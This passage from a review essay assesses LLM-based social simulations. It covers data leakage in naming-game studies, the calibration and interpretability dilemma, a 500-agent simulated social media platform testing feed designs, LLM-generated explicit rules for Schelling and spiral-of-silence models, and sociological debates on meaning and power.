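Leakage could well explain the individual moves, because repeating a success and copying the partner after a failure are obvious strategies in a coordination game, and a model could have learned them from any description of one. Simple programmed agents without an LLM also reach agreement in the naming game, and about as quickly, so Barrie and Törnberg are right that convergence alone is a weak finding. But calling the result "trivial" goes too far, because the four agents show that repeating successes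 is not enough.

The network experiment described earlier also counts against the idea that the agents merely remember how such games end. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert gave their agents a list of recent plays, with no rule that discarded letters after a match. More clustered networks kept more rival letters in use than evenly connected ones. The agents' prompts contained no information about the network, so remembering that such games end in agreement could not have produced the difference.

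Leakage from training data is a poor explanation of collective bias. There is no known result that M beats Q for a model to have memorized, and different models favor different letters. Leakage is also a poor explanation of Llama 3.1's unprompted switch. Training presumably produced these preferences, but as quirks of each model.

The findings that data leakage explains least well are also the least humanlike. The reply describes the committed-minority results as matching human experiments, but the human experiment cited in the original article found a threshold of 25 percent, far from the agents' thresholds of 2 and 67 percent. Ashery and colleagues say they do not treat their agents as proxies for people, and Barrie and Törnberg's test involved no people. The evidence that humans form conventions in this way comes from laboratory games with human players.

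Leakage weakens even a correct result in simulations meant to represent people. If a model has read about an experiment, reproducing the outcome is little evidence that it would get an unstudied case right. Barrie and Törnberg doubt that disguising a known game with unusual symbols would help, since the model could still recognize its structure. A completely new game would avoid the problem, but researchers would first have to find out how people play it. Leakage can affect people too. Barrie and Törnberg cite research in which economics students were more likely than others to reach the outcome that theory predicts in coordination games.

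## What can these simulations show about human societies?

An agent-based model can be useful to social scientists in two ways. It can fit real data closely enough for them to learn something about the world, or it can be simple enough for them to see why a pattern forms, as with Schelling's checkerboard. In their review, Larooij and Törnberg argue that generative simulations have so far done neither, because the agents are hard to calibrate to real people and their neural networks are too complicated for anyone to trace a group pattern back to its cause.

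In *Too human to model* (2026), Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell described the same dilemma through a thought experiment about how new products spread. They started from an agent-based version of the Bass model, in which each step represents a year. At each step, an agent may adopt the product because of advertising, with probability *p*, or because of its neighbors, with probability *q* times the share of them who already have it. With *p* at 0.01 and *q* at 0.15, an agent has a 1 percent chance of adopting that year if none of its neighbors have the product, and about an 8.4 percent chance if two of its four neighbors do.

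Zeng and colleagues then imagined replacing this rule with conversations between LLM agents, such as the technology enthusiast Novy and the cautious traditionalist Stony. A conversation that would take minutes has to represent a year of changing opinions. The two may chat about the weather or never reach a decision, so the modeler limits the number of turns and tells them to discuss the product. If the modeler also tells them to decide by counting the friends who own it, the conversation serves no purpose, because the agents are following the old rule again. Each fix makes the model easier to understand but removes some of what the LLM was supposed to add.

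The Bass model suits this argument well because it never needed conversations. They are harder to leave out of a simulation of political argument.

### Uses that survive the dilemma

The review suggests three ways forward: testing simulations more rigorously against data, showing that they work reliably in a limited setting, or making the agents easier to interpret. The second is the most modest. For example, a team might show that its agents predict how members of one forum react to new rules, without claiming that the agents would do so for other forums.

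Larooij and Törnberg also suggest treating generative simulation as a new kind of method, useful for early theorizing, quick prototypes and synthetic data. A false lead does little harm in early theorizing if the researcher later tests the idea with people. I am less convinced about synthetic data, because it has to resemble the population it replaces. In work with Pagan, Törnberg found that a classifier could usually distinguish LLM-written replies from human ones.

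Even claims based on exploratory results need limits. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* gives the example of organizational diversity, which case studies find typically does not improve collective performance. A simulation with fairly uniform agents might reproduce that finding but miss the conditions, such as extreme individual bias, under which diversity does improve performance.

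Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*. They identify five problems that they think can be addressed: too little diversity, misrepresentation of particular groups, a tendency to please the user, humanlike answers produced by processes unlike human thinking, and poor performance in unfamiliar situations.

The strongest evidence Anthis and colleagues offer is a 2024 study by Hewitt and colleagues, who had GPT-4 predict the results of 70 preregistered survey experiments with representative US samples. After adjustment for measurement error, the predicted and actual effects correlated at 0.91. Anthis and colleagues at one point call this 91 percent of the variation, but a correlation of 0.91 corresponds to about 83 percent. For unpublished studies that could not have been in the training data, the correlation was 0.94, so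 leakage cannot explain the success. Laypeople scored 0.84 on the same measure and GPT-3.5 scored 0.82, while two versions of GPT-3 scored no higher than 0.25. The improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4 supports the expectation that better models will make better simulators.

GPT-4 did much worse at predicting field experiments and differences between demographic groups. Hewitt and colleagues did not report how well it predicted the results that people found hard to guess, which would be the most useful to predict. In another study that Anthis and colleagues discuss, models were poor at estimating what people would pay for unusual toothpaste flavors, even after training on survey data about common ones. A simulation of a new policy has the same problem, because there are no data yet on how people respond to it.

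Anthis and colleagues recommend giving models more information about each person, training them on social science data, and asking them to predict people's answers as an expert would instead of playing the person. The last approach is harder to use in a generative simulation, because a model still has to write each simulated person's posts. Their paper mostly concerns people simulated one at a time, because they expect larger simulations to depend on getting each response right. Accurate individual responses are probably necessary, but the Prisoner's Dilemma experiments described earlier show that interaction can greatly enlarge an effect that is modest in a single agent.

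The two sides disagree more about future uses than present ones. Anthis and colleagues recommend today's simulations for exploratory work and for pilot studies, which look for flaws in an experiment before real participants take part. They hope later simulations could test what can't be studied with human subjects, such as the effects of large-scale policy changes. Researchers could partly validate these simulations by testing individual components with people.

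### A platform with 500 simulated users

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, simulated a social media platform to test whether design changes could reduce its problems, an experiment that outsiders could hardly run on a real platform. They based the 500 simulated users on respondents to the American National Election Studies, using their age, income, education, religion, party and interests. An LLM expanded each profile into a biography with an occupation and hobbies.

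At each of 10,000 steps, the program picked a random user, who could write a post about one of ten news headlines, repost a message or follow someone. GPT-4o-mini made these choices. The user's timeline contained ten posts, five from followed accounts and five popular ones from other accounts.

Three familiar problems appeared over five runs. The first was political separation, which Larooij and Törnberg measured with the E–I index, the share of links between groups minus the share within them. The index averaged −0.84 on a scale from −1 to 1, meaning that about 92 percent of follows stayed within the same political group.

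Attention was also very unequal. The top tenth of users had 75 to 80 percent of all followers, and a tenth of the posts received 90 percent of the reposts.

The third problem was that more partisan users had more influence, but this effect was weak. The correlation between partisanship and number of followers was only 0.11, which corresponds to about 1 percent of the variation. In one of the five runs, it was 0.01.

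Larooij and Törnberg attribute these patterns to a feedback loop. When someone reposts a message, their followers see who wrote it and may follow the author. Partisan reactions therefore influence who becomes visible, and the new follows influence what people see and repost next.

They then tested six changes, one at a time, with five runs of each:

| Change | Followers of the most-followed user (average) | Main effects |
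|---|---:|---|
| None | 203 | |
| Show posts from non-followed accounts in order of time | 56 | Much less inequality, but a stronger link between partisanship and influence |
| Favor posts with fewer reposts | 132 | Somewhat less inequality |
| Boost posts from political opponents | 188 | Little change |
| Boost posts that score high on empathy and reasoning | 168 | Weaker link between partisanship and influence and slightly less separation, but slightly more inequality |
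| Hide follower and repost counts | 190 | More following and reposting, but little change in the three problems |
| Hide biographies when users decide whom to follow | 192 | Little change |

The chronological feed reduced inequality the most. The Gini coefficient fell from 0.83 to 0.51 for followers and from 0.94 to 0.73 for reposts. It is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has almost everything. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that partisan users gained influence because extreme posts stood out more once the feed stopped favoring popular ones.

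Boosting empathetic and well-reasoned posts raised the E–I index to −0.74, which means the share of follows that crossed political lines rose from about 8 to 13 percent. But one of the five runs of the unchanged platform also reached −0.74, and five runs are not many for judging an effect of this size.

Larooij and Törnberg conclude that all three problems can arise without recommendation algorithms. But their unchanged platform has a simple recommendation algorithm, which fills half of every timeline with popular posts from accounts the user does not follow. The chronological version is a better test of the claim. It left the separation in place and strengthened the partisan advantage, but it removed much of the inequality. The simulation therefore supports their conclusion better for political separation and partisan influence than for inequality.

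This comparison also shows that a generative simulation can explain an outcome when the cause lies in the platform's code, which researchers can read and change. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* argues that the same population may behave very differently under different ranking or moderation rules, and that a simulation without such rules may be unable to represent an intervention that changes what people see. Larooij and Törnberg did include a rule for what agents see, but they have much less insight into why an agent reposts one message rather than another.

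### Does it pass the review's own test?

The review's minimum requirements for good validation were robustness, external grounding and purpose alignment. The platform study does best on robustness. Larooij and Törnberg ran every version five times and found the same general patterns when they repeated the unchanged version with Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-R1. But each run took several hours, so they could not explore the settings systematically.

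The external grounding is weaker. The profiles and headlines come from real data, but Larooij and Törnberg compared the outcomes only with general patterns from earlier research, which they class as a subjective check in their review. Leakage is also a concern, because the models' training data almost certainly includes writing about echo chambers.

Purpose alignment is the biggest problem. The study examines what happens when a platform changes. Even if the unchanged version resembles existing platforms, that is little evidence that its agents would react to a change as people do. A better test would be to simulate a change that a real platform has tried and compare the results. For instance, research on real platforms suggests that chronological feeds often reduce engagement, but this simulation leaves out the user's experience, so its users can't get bored and leave.

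For the same reason, I doubt that the results are upper bounds. Larooij and Törnberg made the changes more extreme than a company would plausibly accept, so they treat the effects as the most such changes could achieve in reality. This assumes that real people respond no more strongly than the agents. If the personas exaggerate partisanship, as some of the survey comparisons suggest, real users might be more willing than the agents to follow political opponents whose posts they see.

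Larooij and Törnberg suggest that meaningful reform may require a more fundamental redesign, and they call their findings "a starting-point for further inquiry". That is a weaker claim than the one in some news headlines, that social media probably can't be fixed. They did not test the six changes in combination, nor did they test removing reposts, which would break the feedback loop they blame.

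### Letting the LLM write the rules

In *Beyond Black-Box Agents*, Tang and Törnberg (2026) use an LLM to help build the simulation but not to run the agents, whose decisions all come from ordinary code. A researcher describes the problem, and the LLM proposes variables and explicit decision rules, turns them into code and suggests robustness checks. The researcher can revise or reject any of this.

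They first tried this on Schelling's model. The LLM's rule gives each agent a score:

score = α × (share of like neighbors) + (1 − α) × (share of nearby squares that are empty)

The agent moves if its score is below its preference for a homogeneous neighborhood. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the neighbors count compared with the empty squares.

Suppose an agent has four neighbors of its own kind, two of the other kind and two empty squares around it, and its threshold is one half. Two-thirds of its neighbors are like it, so it stays under Schelling's rule. Under the LLM's rule, if α is 0.5, its score is 0.5 × 0.67 + 0.5 × 0.25, or about 0.46, so it moves. It would stay if α were at least 0.6, but Tang and Törnberg give no value for α. With α at 0.5 and a threshold of 0.6, even an agent surrounded by eight of its own kind would leave, because none of the squares around it are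 empty.

The example shows that the extra term can alter the decision, although Tang and Törnberg write that it adds clarity "without altering the core mechanism". They still obtained segregated clusters, and segregation was highest when the threshold was between 0.5 and 0.6. The best argument for their approach is that anyone can find the extra term, work out what it does and delete it. An odd preference inside an LLM agent would be much harder to find.

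Tang and Törnberg acknowledge that the LLM may have reproduced Schelling's model from its training data. Their prompt also supplied much of the model, including the grid, the eight neighbors and the preference for a homogeneous neighborhood. They therefore tried a less formalized subject, the spiral of silence, a theory from the 1970s that people keep quiet when they believe most others disagree with them. This reduces the risk that the LLM is reproducing an existing model but does not remove it, since researchers had simulated the spiral before.

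In the simulation, 80 agents represented people and 20 represented AI accounts that always spoke. Sixty percent of all agents held one opinion and 40 percent the other. Each simulated person estimated the support for their opinion from their neighbors and a sample of published messages. If this estimate was lower than their fear of isolation, they lost confidence, and they fell silent once their confidence dropped too low. Otherwise, they gained confidence and spoke.

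Averaged over 30 runs, about 80 percent of the people in the minority ended up silent. When the simulated media made minority opinions more visible, the gap between the two groups shrank, and with enough boosting it disappeared. One drawback was that more of the majority fell silent.

The 30 runs show that the rules reliably produce this pattern, but not that people follow the rules. Tang and Törnberg's prompt stated that people who feel outnumbered are less likely to speak, so a silent minority is unsurprising. The figure of 80 percent depends on how the model sets fear and confidence, and Tang and Törnberg did not compare it with human data. Because the rule is readable, researchers can see what to measure. They could show people different mixes of opinion, ask whether they would speak, and replace the LLM's estimate with the answers.

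This approach avoids the dilemma by returning to simple, explicit rules. But its agents no longer talk to one another, so it is again open to the objection that they are too simple to represent people.

### Meaning and power

*Social Physics in the Age of Generative AI* (2026), by Törnberg and the urban geographer Uitermark, considers what language adds to such models. The essay appeared in *Sociologica*, in a debate about whether AI could help establish a "social physics", a science of universal laws of society. Törnberg and Uitermark think such laws are impossible because people are reflexive, meaning they can learn about a regularity in their own behavior and change it. Unlike a flock of birds, nations and markets also depend on shared beliefs.

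Older agent-based models mostly left out meaning and reflexivity. Törnberg and Uitermark see an opportunity to bring both into simulation with LLM agents, which can argue about a norm, reinterpret it and persuade one another. They recommend using these simulations as "tools for thinking", to raise new questions and expose hidden assumptions, and warn against treating them as authoritative "tools for knowing".

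They also argue that LLM agents do nothing to address power, institutions and historical inequality. Schelling's model starts with two groups and their preferences, which a serious study of segregation would have to explain. If the residents were LLM agents, they could discuss why they want to move, but segregation would still look like the result of their choices alone if the simulation had no bank that refused mortgages in Black districts.

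A modeler could add the bank, just as Larooij and Törnberg added rules for what users see. The simulation might then show how the bank's power affects a neighborhood, but not how the bank got it, because the modeler gave the bank that power.

Carrie Friese, another contributor to the debate, thinks that reflexive agents are not enough for an interpretive social science. According to Marres's summary in *Social Physics, or the Interpretative Turn?* (2026), interpretation also requires attention to particular situations, bodies and feelings, and much of this is lost when researchers rely on computers to collect and analyze their material. A fieldworker at a town meeting might notice who stops talking when the mayor walks in, whereas a simulated meeting contains only what the modeler and the LLM put into it.

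In *Is Language Social Action?*, Castelle (2026) instead criticizes sociology for long neglecting language as a form of social action. He argues that the agents in its older models could cooperate, defect or trade but could not speak. In his view, the successes and failures of LLM agents can help test theories of how language works in social life. He also notes that these agents have no bodies and that their models' parameters do not change with each interaction. If one agent persuades another, the change lasts only as long as the program keeps a record of it and includes that record in later prompts.
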